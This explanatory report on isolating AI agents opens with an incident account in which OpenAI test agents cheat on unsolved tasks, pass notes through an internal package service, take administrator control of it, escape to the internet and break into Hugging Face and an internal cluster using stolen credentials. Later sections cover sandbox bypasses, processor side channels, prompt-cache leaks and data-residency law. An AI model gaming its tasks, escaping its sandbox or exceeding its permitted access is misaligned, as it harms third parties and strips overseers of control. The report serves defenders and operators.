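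OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in largely to cheating. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that were stuck looked for the answers elsewhere and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. They also used Artifactory as a message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

Agents had used the same service in similar ways during training. They began leaving one another notes there in May and had reached the internet through it by 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this activity at the time. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After Artifactory crashed on 4 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders removed a credential that many agents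 shared, blocked the known flaws and rebuilt the service. OpenAI restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

On 10 July, an agent found credentials belonging to 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. By 13 July, agents had run commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained full administrator rights on at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator-level access to one of Hugging Face's server clusters. OpenAI (2026) added in an update to its first disclosure that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. Agents later took administrator control of a research cluster within OpenAI.

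Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual use of accounts connected with Artifactory. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI had connected its agents to the break-in a week after it ended.

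OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests, removed Artifactory from that research environment and at first blocked all outgoing traffic. It also required every job there to run in a microVM. Its new design has two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one for the whole cluster. High-risk jobs may not reach the internet, even through another service, except for a restricted service that supplies cached content. OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions.

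The original sandbox was not entirely sound. On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine running its sandbox. OpenAI's network controls blocked its attempt to connect to the internet from there, and it reached the internet through Artifactory instead.

This account comes mostly from OpenAI, although the security company CrowdStrike checked its key findings. The models were running without the safeguards in OpenAI's products. In preliminary tests, OpenAI's usual harness and instructions reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. An ordinary customer's agent is therefore much less likely to attempt such an attack, but a customer's package service could have the same weakness.

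### Every approved service extends the agent's reach

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) argues that an agent that can take over a service on its allowlist can reach everything that service can reach. OpenAI's agents needed only one internal service to reach the whole internet. A short allowlist can therefore still allow broad access, so an operator also has to check what each listed service can contact.

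GitLab advises operators to let a package service connect only to the registries it needs. Operators should also block functions that aren't needed to download packages, such as administration pages, and watch for unusual traffic. Any internal service that an untrusted agent can reach needs the same protection as one exposed to the internet. Limiting Artifactory's connections would have made it much less useful to OpenAI's agents, but it would not have cut them off completely, since anyone can publish packages on many public registries.

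An agent may be able to get data past the allowlist without taking over an approved server. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports a flaw in Vercel Sandbox that the security start-up AIR disclosed in October. AIR found that an agent could misuse the way servers check digital certificates to make an approved server pass data to a server outside the allowlist. Vercel's firewall would detect only the permitted connection.

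AIR had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in an attack, but could not rule it out. It said Vercel had asked for time because it did not yet know how to fix the flaw. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR believes the flaw had existed for a long time. If so, it was probably present in August, when Vercel (2026) offered researchers up to $1 million in total for ways past its microVM or firewall. Until there is a fix, operators can shorten the allowlist to leave an agent fewer servers to misuse, or block network access entirely so that it can't reach any.

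### What lies within reach on each kind of host

A cloud sandbox usually starts with few files, but the provider may attach an identity role, which is a set of permissions to use the customer's other cloud services. Programs commonly get temporary credentials for that role from a metadata service, an internal address that responds to requests from the machine itself. This means the customer doesn't have to store a password, but an agent that can reach the address may also be able to get the credentials. OpenAI's agents collected credentials this way from Hugging Face's servers.

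The role also determined how much an attacker could steal through the DNS gap in Amazon's Code Interpreter. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reports that the default role in AWS's starter toolkit can grant read access to every storage bucket in the customer's account and full access to its stored secrets. With that role, an agent could read much of a company's data without leaving its microVM.

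On a company's premises, the internal network is often the larger risk, because databases, file servers and equipment may accept connections from any machine inside the company with few further checks. Hugging Face used network restrictions to protect some of its code, but OpenAI's agents got around them by using stolen credentials to add an outside machine to Hugging Face's private network. An agent on a company server may already be inside such a network.

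An agent on a laptop can reach more than the owner's files and signed-in accounts. VPN Central's *Claude Code sandbox bypass could expose credentials and source code* notes that coding agents often run near cloud credentials and internal documentation. In one attack described in Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, a malicious software package looked for an AI coding agent on the victim's computer and used it to search for secrets. At home, the laptop may also be able to reach the router's settings page, cameras and shared drives, which the employer's firewall doesn't protect.

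Each kind of host makes different controls easy to apply.

| Host | Easier controls | Harder controls |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | A separate role for each agent, a private network, and a ready-made firewall or credential proxy | Checking how the provider's firewall and name lookup work |
| On premises | A separate network for agents, firewall rules on equipment they can't reach, or no internet connection at all | Building a credential proxy and maintaining the package service |
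| Edge | Access to one project folder only, and the owner's approval for risky actions | Separating the agent from the owner's accounts, and applying the same network rules wherever the laptop goes |

The cloud has the most ready-made controls, but the customer often has to turn them on or replace a permissive default. A company with its own network can impose stricter limits if it has staff to design and maintain them. A laptop is the hardest to restrict because an agent there is useful largely for its access to the owner's work. An employer that manages the laptop can enforce some network rules, but someone working alone has to set them up themselves.

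An agent keeps its access to online accounts when it moves to another host. If a user has connected it to a mailbox, it can read the mail from a data centre as easily as from a laptop. Trend Micro describes a breach at Vercel, disclosed in April 2026, in which an attacker used an outside AI tool's access to a work account to reach settings that Vercel stored for its customers. The account's owner or administrator has to limit or withdraw such access in the account itself.

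## What can go wrong when many customers' agents share the same infrastructure?

An agent's sandbox does nothing while the harness waits for the model's reply. If the agent's commands run for one second in every ten, a server reserved for that agent is idle 90% of the time. A provider can put ten such agents on one server and pay for one machine instead of ten, as long as the agents don't all need the processor at once. Sharing also saves money on the machines that run the model. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most model inference, reads the model's parameters from memory at every step and can apply them to many customers' requests in one pass.

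Engineers call this arrangement multi-tenancy. The provider has to keep customers apart at every layer they share: the processor, the GPU, the model server, the stores that hold agents' memory, the servers that give agents access to tools, and the system that manages them all. A microVM protects only some of these layers. An agent running in one may still send its prompts through a cache that other customers use, and its company's records may be in the same database as a competitor's.

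### Leaks through the processor

The memory tables described earlier confine a virtual machine to the memory its hypervisor assigns, but tenants on one server still share parts of the processor that keep traces of recent work. A program can sometimes infer another program's data from those traces, which security researchers call a side channel.

Many of these leaks come from the way processors save time. When a program could continue in more than one way, the processor predicts the continuation from past behaviour and starts on it immediately. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched stays in its cache, a small and fast memory. Cached data loads faster, so an attacker who times memory accesses can work out what the processor fetched. If the attacker can also influence the predictions, they can make another program fetch data from a location that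 depends on a secret, and infer the secret from the timings. Spectre, a family of attacks known since 2018, works this way.

In September 2025 Graf, Rüegge and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed that a virtual machine could attack its host in this way. On AMD's Zen processors, the branch predictor, which makes the guesses, does not distinguish between a virtual machine and the host. Their attack, VMScape, trained the predictor from inside a virtual machine and made the QEMU device program leak its memory. The abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)* (2025) reports that the attack leaked 32 bytes per second on an AMD Zen 4 host, enough to expose disk encryption keys. At that speed, an attacker who knows where to look could read a 32-byte key in a second, but reading a gigabyte would take about a year.

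VMScape reads the device program that serves the attacker's own virtual machine, so it does not directly read another customer's. Other customers are at risk if that program holds a secret that also protects their data.

Linux developers changed the kernel to clear the branch predictor before control returns from a virtual machine to its device program. This mainly slows workloads that switch between the two often, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-40300*, and the ETH researchers found the slowdown minimal in common cases. According to Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025), existing mitigations can address the problem on Intel processors.

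Some administrators learned of the VMScape flaw late. Solar Designer (2025), in *Re: CVE-2025-40300 / VMScape*, posted the details to a security mailing list in mid-November, two months after the disclosure. A reader had learned of the flaw from an Ubuntu security notice and wondered why nobody had mentioned it on the list. Another contributor explained that processor makers warn the developers of operating systems and hypervisors through their own channels. A cloud provider that writes its own hypervisor may therefore get an early warning that a company with a few servers does not.

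Another attack did leak data from one virtual machine to another. In *Rain* (2026), Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues combined two weaknesses that each seemed harmless after earlier fixes. The first, L1TF, affects older Intel processors. When a guest uses an address that its page table marks as absent, the processor may briefly skip the hypervisor's translation and use whatever the cache holds for that location. This works only for data already in the cache. The second weakness is a load that the host performs after the processor guesses wrong, which the researchers used to bring the data they wanted into the cache.

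*Rain* describes a combined attack that obtained the private encryption key of a web server in another virtual machine on a commercial cloud. According to the abstract, the attack took 15 hours on average, with other activity on the machine.

VUSec, the Amsterdam research group behind the work, concluded that the attack put customer data at direct risk on Google's cloud, while on AWS it weakened security without directly endangering customer data. CyberScoop reports that AWS had limited the leak to non-sensitive data about the host. The researchers used dedicated hosts in both clouds to avoid harming anyone. Google paid them $151,515, its highest cloud bounty at the time, according to the page for their talk at WHY2025, a hacker camp in the Netherlands.

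Many agent tasks take much less than fifteen hours, so an attacker would have little time to read a sandbox that the provider deletes after ten minutes. Databases and credential services run for months, which gives an attacker more time.

Researchers continue to find similar leaks. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) systematically tested isolation boundaries and found a leak between virtual machines on AMD Zen 4 processors, in which a value the victim had used affected the timing of the attacker's operations. The paper reports that mitigations were in place before publication.

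### Sharing GPUs

A provider can assign a whole GPU to one customer, divide it into partitions, or let several customers' jobs take turns on it. Most agents' sandboxes need no GPU because the model runs elsewhere. Sharing a GPU is a risk mainly when the provider runs customers' own containerized models or agents on shared GPU servers.

Operators commonly install the NVIDIA Container Toolkit so that containers can use NVIDIA GPUs. Each time such a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host with full administrator rights. *NVIDIAScape*, an account by researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz, describes a flaw in this step (CVE-2025-23266, severity 9.0 out of 10). The helper inherited settings from the container image, the package of files from which the container starts. A customer could write a malicious image whose settings made the helper run the customer's code,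 and then read or change the data and models of everyone else on the machine.

Wiz demonstrated the escape by writing a harmless file to a host. It reported the flaw to NVIDIA on 17 May 2025 and published the details on 17 July, two days after NVIDIA's security bulletin. CISA's assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) lists no exploitation as of 18 July. That was only a day after Wiz's post, so the assessment does not cover any later attacks on unpatched servers.

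The attack takes effect when a container starts, so an agent inside a running container could not have used the flaw from there. It would have needed permission to build an image and start it on a GPU server, which some coding agents have because their work includes deploying programs.

Wiz had disclosed a similar flaw in the same toolkit in 2024, and its researchers had also used container escapes to reach sensitive customer data at two cloud services, Replicate and DigitalOcean. Wiz advises providers to supplement containers with at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualization. Wiz sells security products, but the two toolkit flaws are good evidence for its advice, since each let an attacker take over the host completely.

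### How a fast reply can reveal another customer's prompt

A model server can leak information even when no one escapes from a sandbox. The harness resends the whole record on every turn of a task, and prompt caching saves the server from processing much of the same text again. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model computes intermediate values that depend only on that token and the ones before it. When two prompts begin with the same text, the values for that text are identical, so the server can store and reuse them.

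A server can cache the results of processing a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text, so the reply starts sooner. Suppose all customers share one cache, and a law firm's agent begins every prompt with a description of a confidential takeover. If another customer guesses the description, sends it to the same service and gets the first word of the reply unusually quickly, the speed suggests that somebody recently sent the same text. The guess has to match from the first word, because the server can't reuse anything after the first difference.

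In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for this leak in September and early October 2024. They used their own accounts as both victim and attacker. Their prompts consisted of 5,000 random letters, so it was practically impossible that anyone else had sent the same text.

The researchers tried to produce a cache hit by sending a prompt up to 25 times from the victim's account, then sending a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending from the attacker's account. For a cache miss, they sent a new random prompt. They measured how long the first token of the reply took to arrive, collecting 250 measurements for each case.

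If the server doesn't share a cache between the accounts, the two sets of times should follow the same distribution. Let *F*(*t*) be the proportion of replies that start within time *t*. The researchers used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which calculates the largest gap between the two curves:

*D* = max over *t* of [*F*_hit(*t*) − *F*_miss(*t*)]

A large positive *D* means the supposed hits were faster. The researchers reported caching only if a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests, and they used a stricter threshold when they ran several tests on the same service.

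Researchers detected caching at eight providers. At seven of them (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate), customers in different organisations shared a cache. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache belonged to an embedding model, which converts text into numbers for searching. The chat models they tested from OpenAI and Anthropic shared a cache only within one organisation, as the companies' documentation stated.

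The test could miss a provider's cache. DeepSeek, for example, kept a separate cache for each user, but the test found no difference in reply times.

Gu and colleagues also measured how well an attacker could tell hits from misses. Most services scored around 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.5. Accuracy stayed fairly high for prompts of roughly 1,000 tokens or more and fell towards guessing for very short ones. Agents' prompts contain long instructions and records, so agents are more exposed than people who type brief questions. The attack is also cheap, since a full test of a chat model cost between $1.69 and $8.44.

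The researchers told the providers about the leaks in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publication. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding service before the paper came out. The findings apply to the services as they were in 2024, so a customer today has to check the provider's current policy.

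The leak lets an attacker confirm a guess about someone's prompt, but not read the prompt directly. Gu and colleagues could not extract a prompt one token at a time, because each position has many possible tokens and one mistake makes all later guesses fail. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, because the attacker's own first attempt may have put the text in the cache.

An earlier laboratory attack reportedly recovered prompts, but it avoided network delays, cleared the cache between measurements and needed more than 200 measurements per token on average. A form with known wording and a gap for a name or diagnosis might be an easier target, since the attacker would only have to guess the missing part.

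### Stored memory, tool servers and the management system

An agent that keeps notes or searches company documents often uses a vector store, a database that represents each passage as a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. A provider may put every customer's passages in one store and label each with its owner. Every search must then filter out passages that belong to other customers. If a programmer forgets the filter in one function, the search returns the closest match, whoever owns it. The harness adds that passage to the model's input, and the agent may repeat it in an answer or save it in its notes.

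Asana, which makes project management software, had a bug in a server that agents used to read and change work in Asana. The server used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The bug could have let MCP users see other organisations' information, including projects, teams and tasks, according to the security company UpGuard (2025), which quotes Asana's notice to customers. The exposure was limited to the types of data that the user's own permissions allowed.

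Asana released the server on 1 May 2025, apparently with the bug already in it. It discovered the problem on 4 June, took the server offline and corrected the code. Asana's status page described the interruption only as maintenance until 16 June, when the company announced the bug and notified customers, according to the copy of the page in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025). The server returned on 17 June. Asana had reset every connection to it, so customers had to reconnect their accounts manually, according to SANS's *NewsBites* (2025).

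The bug affected about 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. UpGuard found no indication that attackers had used the bug or that anyone had viewed another organisation's information. Asana still asked customers to check what they had accessed through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs. Deleting data is harder when an agent has accessed it than when a person has viewed it on a screen, because copies may remain in conversation records, in the agent's notes and on the model vendor's servers.

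A similar fault at Vanta, which sells security compliance software, did send data to the wrong customers. In May 2025 the company found that a change to its code had moved employee names, roles and details of security settings between customers' accounts. Vanta said under 4% of its customers were affected, which could mean several hundred companies, according to BeyondMachines' *Vanta leaks customer data due to product code change* (2025). Agent platforms depend on the same kind of code to separate customers, although this incident did not involve an agent.

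The provider's management system creates sandboxes, issues credentials and stores settings for all customers. Someone who controls it can reach many customers without escaping from any sandbox. The breaches at Vercel and Hugging Face described earlier both involved this kind of access.

### Do application errors leak more than broken hardware isolation?

In these cases, errors in application code exposed real customers' data without any attacker. VMScape, *Rain* and the prompt-cache audit were demonstrations by researchers. Vanta is the clearest case of harm because data ended up in other customers' accounts. At Asana, data may have been open to other customers for about five weeks, but nobody has shown that anyone read it.

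Application errors are likely to be more common than attacks through the processor, because every function that reads customer data needs a correct permission check and developers change those functions often. An attack through the processor requires specialist knowledge, a place on the same machine as the victim and, in the case of *Rain*, many hours. The *Rain* researchers told CyberScoop that such flaws are probably not much of a threat to regular users. They regarded public clouds as different because their business is to run other people's code on shared hardware. Agent platforms do this too, and much of that code has not been reviewed by a person.

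But known incidents are a biased sample. When an application sends a record to the wrong customer, the error may appear in a log or on someone's screen. An attacker who reads a key through processor timings leaves no such evidence, so the theft could go unnoticed. A hardware flaw can also affect every provider that uses the same processor, while the Asana bug affected one feature of one product. Two application errors and a handful of demonstrations are too few to compare how often the two kinds of leak occur. Still, a customer who asks only whether a provider uses microVMs will miss the application layer, where real exposures have occurred.

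### What separation costs

Providers can reduce these risks by giving each customer separate resources, but they lose some of the savings from sharing.

| Remedy | What it protects against | What it leaves exposed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt cache for each customer | Timing leaks between customers | Users who share one customer account | The server processes text again when several customers send the same beginning |
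| Separate encryption key for each customer | Reading stored data with another customer's key | Data for which faulty code selects the owner's key | Managing many keys; searching encrypted data is harder |
| Single-tenant host | Leaks to other customers through a shared processor or GPU | Shared databases, tool servers and management systems | The customer pays for idle capacity |
| New sandbox for each task | Data left over from an earlier task; long attacks on one sandbox | Leaks while the task is running | Start-up time, and reinstalling or reloading whatever the task needs |

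Gu and colleagues expect that giving each user a separate cache would keep most of the speed benefit, because different users seldom send prompts that begin with the same long text. This is less true of agents, since everyone who uses the same coding agent may send the same long instructions and list of tools. The provider could share the cached values for that common text, which contains no customer data, and keep the rest separate.

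An agent vendor may send all its customers' requests to the model provider through a single account. The provider would then treat those customers as one organisation and might let them share a cache. The vendor would have to keep them separate itself, and its customers may not know whether it has done so.

A provider could also delay cached replies so that they take as long as others. Customers would lose the speed benefit, but the provider would still save processing time. The delays would also prevent customers from using response times to learn about the model. Gu and colleagues used response times to work out the general design of OpenAI's embedding model, which the company had not published, and a separate cache for each user would not have stopped them.

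The protection that per-customer encryption keys provide depends on which part of the system chooses the key. If the tool server can request any customer's key, a bug like Asana's could make it decrypt and return the wrong customer's data. A separate key service that checks the signed-in user's identity would refuse a request for another customer's key, but the provider would have to maintain and secure that service too.

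A single-tenant host is the most expensive remedy when agents are idle most of the time. In the example with ten agents, a customer with only one would pay for the whole server. A large company can recover much of that cost by running its own agents side by side. Customers who also distrust the provider can consider encrypted memory, which addresses that separate threat.

### Teams are tenants too

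When a company runs agents on its own cluster, its departments share processors, GPUs, model servers and databases, even though no outside customers do. Human resources may have salary records that engineers should not see, and a legal team may be working on a merger that only a few people know about. A prompt cache shared across the company could let one employee test guesses about another team's documents. Gu and colleagues consider the privacy risk within an organisation slight because its owner controls who belongs to it. They suggest that a company can create separate organisations with its provider for groups that should not see each other's information.

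Employees are usually easier to identify and hold accountable than anonymous cloud customers, but an outsider who hijacks an agent can act through a job that a trusted employee is running on the cluster. The flaw in NVIDIA's toolkit also affected company-owned servers, where the company's own staff had to install the fix.

Like cloud providers, companies often put several teams' containers on one GPU server to keep expensive hardware busy. They can reserve servers for the teams with the most sensitive data, run other teams' agents in virtual machines, and configure the model server to keep a separate cache for each team. A small company may find it cheaper to give only the team with the most sensitive data its own server and let everyone else share.

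## Where does an agent's data go, and does keeping it in one country protect it?

Cloud providers often promise to keep a customer's data in a chosen region. This promise usually concerns data residency, which is where the data is stored. Processing location is where a computer works on the data, for instance when a model reads a prompt. Data sovereignty concerns whose laws and orders apply to the data, wherever it is. A file can be stored in Frankfurt, processed for a few seconds by a model in Virginia, and subject to orders from both German and American courts.

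Providers increasingly offer regional storage and regional processing as separate options. OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025) announced European storage in February 2025, but according to an update, ChatGPT's business customers could not choose to have the model run in Europe until January 2026.

### One insurance claim, many copies

Suppose a German insurer uses an agent to handle car insurance claims. The insurer rents the model and the agent's storage from a provider that promises to store content in the EU. A policyholder reports a collision and uploads an accident form, a repair estimate and a doctor's letter about a neck injury.

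Software extracts the text from these documents, and the harness sends it to the model. The agent then searches the insurer's records for the policy and two earlier claims, which become part of the next prompt. The model server caches the processed prompt for the next turn.

Next, the agent asks an outside service whether the repair estimate is reasonable and searches the web for the weather at the time of the collision. It saves a note that the policyholder has reported neck pain before and drafts a decision for an employee to approve. Meanwhile, the provider writes logs and makes backups. If something fails, one of the provider's support engineers in another country may open the record.

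| Copy | What it contains | Does "stored in the EU" cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply | The uploaded documents and the record of the task | Saved copies, yes; processing by the model, only with a separate promise |
| Text extracted from uploads | The form, the estimate and the doctor's letter | The saved text, yes; the extraction itself, not always |
| Retrieved documents | The policy and earlier claims | In the provider's document store, yes; in a prompt, the prompt's limits apply |
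| Model cache | Values computed from the prompt | Not always, since the cache is usually on the machines that run the model |
| Tool calls | Details for the repair service, and the web search | No |
| Long-term memory | The note about neck pain | Yes, if the promise includes the memory feature |
| Logs | Prompts and replies in some; account names and usage in others | Content, usually; account and usage data, often not |
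| Backups | Copies of the saved records | Only if the promise includes them |
| Support access | Whatever the engineer can open | No, because the engineer may be elsewhere |

Gaps in data residency promises are easy to miss because they concern routine steps. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* promises to keep backups in the chosen region and, for eligible customers, to run the model there. But the promise about running the model covers only work done on GPUs. CPUs in other regions may still extract text from uploaded PDF and Word files, so a doctor's letter meant to stay in Europe could leave before the model processes it.

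For developers who build their own agents, OpenAI excludes "system data" from its data residency promise. This includes billing records, usage statistics and the template that tells the model which fields to fill in. An insurer should therefore keep personal details out of the template.

Tool calls are the largest gap because they can send data to outside services. OpenAI warns that data sent to an outside MCP server is subject to that server's policies. Anthropic gives the same warning about services such as Slack and Google Drive, which process data on their own infrastructure.

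A provider's promise about where data stays can exclude some of its own tools. Microsoft's *Grounding agents with Bing Search tools* explains that an agent's Bing searches leave the geographic boundary of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and that the company's usual data protection contract does not apply to them. The insurer's weather search needs only a place and a time, but the model writes the query and might add the policyholder's name and injury.

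### What the providers promise

The table compares five providers' documentation. The entry for Bedrock, Amazon's model service, is based on AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference*, and the entry for Anthropic is based on its *Data residency*. The Google Cloud and Microsoft entries cover the services those companies use to rent out models.

| Provider | Where it stores data | Where the model runs | Exceptions and limits |
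|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (API) | Europe, for approved customers | Europe, for supported models and features | Account and usage data; outside tools |
| Anthropic (API) | United States only | United States, or anywhere (the default) | Outside services the customer connects |
| Google Cloud | The location the customer chooses | EU, with an EU endpoint; anywhere, with the global one | Only some models can run within a single European country |
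| Microsoft Foundry | The customer's chosen geography | That geography, any EU member state, or anywhere, depending on the option | Bing searches; batch jobs may run anywhere |
| AWS Bedrock | The AWS Region that receives the request | One Region, several within the EU, or worldwide, depending on the option | Some features choose the Region automatically |

A provider's European region may extend beyond the EU. OpenAI's includes Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). In Britain, Japan and several other countries, OpenAI offers local storage but not local processing.

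Providers send requests between regions because GPUs are scarce and demand varies. With AWS's European option, a request that arrives in Germany may go to a data centre in another EU country. AWS fixes the destinations for a regional option like this when it creates the option, but it adds new destinations to its worldwide option over time. A customer that chooses the worldwide option therefore accepts that its requests may later go to countries that are not on the list today.

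With some features, AWS makes this choice for the customer. Since 10 May 2026, Bedrock's tool for searching structured company data has automatically selected a Region within the customer's geography, according to AWS's *Cross-region inference for knowledge bases with structured data store*. AWS's service for grading agents' work does the same, though AWS's *Cross region inference* describes how customers can avoid this by building their own graders. Both keep requests within the geography, so the automatic selection matters mainly to an insurer that has promised to keep data in Germany.

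Regional processing can cost more. OpenAI charges 10% extra for regional service on its newer models, and Anthropic charges 10% extra to keep processing in the United States. AWS's *Regional availability by models* lists lower prices for some models if the customer accepts worldwide processing.

Keeping data in one country can also limit the choice of models. In Google's Gemini Enterprise, EU customers can use Gemini 3.6 Flash only through the global region. An administrator who switches the model on sees a warning that requests will leave the EU, according to Google Cloud's *Data residency for Gemini Enterprise Standard and Plus Editions*. A single administrator who wants a newer model can therefore undo a restriction that the legal department negotiated.

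The same model can also come with different data location options from different sellers. An insurer that buys Claude directly from Anthropic cannot choose European storage. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the customer's choice of endpoint or routing option determines where Claude runs. In Microsoft Foundry, the only regional option for Claude is the United States. InfoQ (2026) quotes a consultant who said in July that a large Dutch bank refused to use Claude through Foundry for this reason.

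All of this depends on the providers' own statements, which customers can do little to check. Anthropic's API reports where it processed each request, which helps the insurer find its own configuration mistakes, but that report also comes from Anthropic.

### When may personal data leave the EU?

Chapter V of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to send personal data outside the European Economic Area (EEA) under conditions meant to preserve the level of protection. A transfer can occur even when no file moves. If a support company in India opens the German policyholder's record on a European server, it has received personal data outside the EEA.

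The simplest legal basis for a transfer is an adequacy decision under Article 45 of the GDPR, in which the European Commission finds that a country offers protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. Otherwise, the insurer usually needs standard contractual clauses, contract terms that the Commission has approved. A group of companies can also adopt binding corporate rules for transfers among its members. There are narrower exceptions, such as a person's explicit consent. The doctor's letter must also meet the GDPR's stricter rules on health data.

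In July 2023, the European Commission adopted an adequacy decision for the United States, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. It covers only American companies that certify that they follow its rules. The EU's highest court had struck down two earlier arrangements, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020 (Satish, 2026, *Third Time's the Charm?*). To meet the court's objections, a US executive order limited intelligence agencies' access to data and provided for a Data Protection Review Court to handle Europeans' complaints.

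Philippe Latombe, a French politician, challenged the new arrangement, arguing that the review court was not independent and that American agencies still collected too much data in bulk. The EU's General Court rejected his case in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). Latombe appealed the following month. *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* (Scott, 2026) reported in May that the EU's highest court would hear the case at the end of 2026 at the earliest.

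Two changes in the US have given the framework's critics new arguments. In January 2025 the US government removed three members of the five-seat board that reviews the framework's privacy safeguards, leaving too few members to make decisions. The US Supreme Court later ruled, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, against the independence of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces many of the promises American companies make under the framework. The privacy group noyb argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the ruling has major implications for data transfers.

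Officials who oversee the framework disagree. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reports that representatives of the Commission and the US Department of Commerce both said in November that the ruling did not threaten the framework. They have an interest in defending an agreement they administer, and noyb has campaigned against such agreements for years. The dispute is about how much independence EU law requires of a foreign regulator. Latombe's appeal may not settle it, because the General Court assessed US law as it stood in 2023. Later changes may need a new case or a new decision by the Commission.

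If the framework is invalidated, the insurer can use standard contractual clauses with its American suppliers instead. Satish describes these as costlier and less flexible. They may also be less certain than they seem, because a company using them must check whether the destination country's law undermines them. A ruling against American surveillance law would also cast doubt on the clauses.

Keeping storage and processing in the EU makes the insurer less dependent on the outcome of this litigation. The insurer would still need a legal basis for support access from outside the EEA, calls to an American repair service and any searches that contain personal data.

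### Can an American court reach data in Frankfurt?

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. Congress passed the Act during a dispute over a warrant for emails that Microsoft kept in Ireland.

Suppose American prosecutors investigating a fraud ring believe the German insurer's claim files contain evidence. They persuade a US judge that there is probable cause, obtain a warrant for particular records and serve it on the insurer's American cloud provider. The provider must then produce those records from Frankfurt if it can retrieve them. The warrant does not give prosecutors access to the rest of the server.

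Even a European provider may fall under US jurisdiction if it does enough business in the United States. Separately, section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows US intelligence agencies to collect data on people living abroad who are not US citizens.

A provider could break American law by refusing an American order for personal data, or EU law by obeying it. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order to transfer personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. Without such an agreement, another part of Chapter V may still permit the transfer.

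In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Microsoft representatives under oath. Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, said he could not guarantee that the company would never give French citizens' data to the American authorities without France's agreement. He added that this had never happened.

American providers reply that they examine each order, challenge those they consider unlawful and try to direct the authorities to the customer. They also stress that such orders rarely succeed. AWS said in 2025 that no request since it began counting in 2020 had led it to give the US government any business or government content stored outside the United States.

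These statements come from the companies, but they suggest that an American warrant is an unlikely danger for a motor insurer. They are less reassuring for a ministry or a defence company, whose data a foreign government might want. A record of no disclosures is also weak evidence of what future governments will do, and the law may bar a provider from telling a customer about an order.

Providers also offer encryption. If the insurer holds the only key, a provider ordered to hand over data can supply it only in unreadable form. This works for backups and archives, but a model normally needs the prompt unencrypted, so the provider's system decrypts it first. A confidential VM is designed to keep the data unreadable to the provider even while the model processes it.

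Customer-managed keys can also depend on American companies. OpenAI lets customers encrypt stored content with their own keys, but only through the key services of AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft's Azure. An insurer that keeps its keys with a German company would have to copy them to one of those services.

### What is a sovereign cloud?

Providers use the term "sovereign cloud" for services with extra protection against foreign control. In June 2025, shortly after the Senate hearing, Microsoft announced several such services. In one, staff who live in Europe supervise remote access to customers' data. Another runs Microsoft's software on hardware in the customer's own building. Microsoft also supports clouds that European companies operate, including Bleu in France and Delos Cloud in Germany.

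AWS built a separate European Sovereign Cloud, which has its first data centres in the German state of Brandenburg and is managed separately through German subsidiaries. Its features can differ from those in AWS's other Regions, so an insurer has to check that the model and tools it wants are available in the sovereign cloud.

The arrangements protect against different risks. European staff reduce the chance that an engineer abroad opens a file, but the American parent company may still have legal control of the subsidiary. A cloud owned and run by a European company is harder for an American court to reach, though it may depend on Microsoft for updates. Dutch politician Reinier van Lanschot says the wider worry about that dependence is that "someone else can switch it off".

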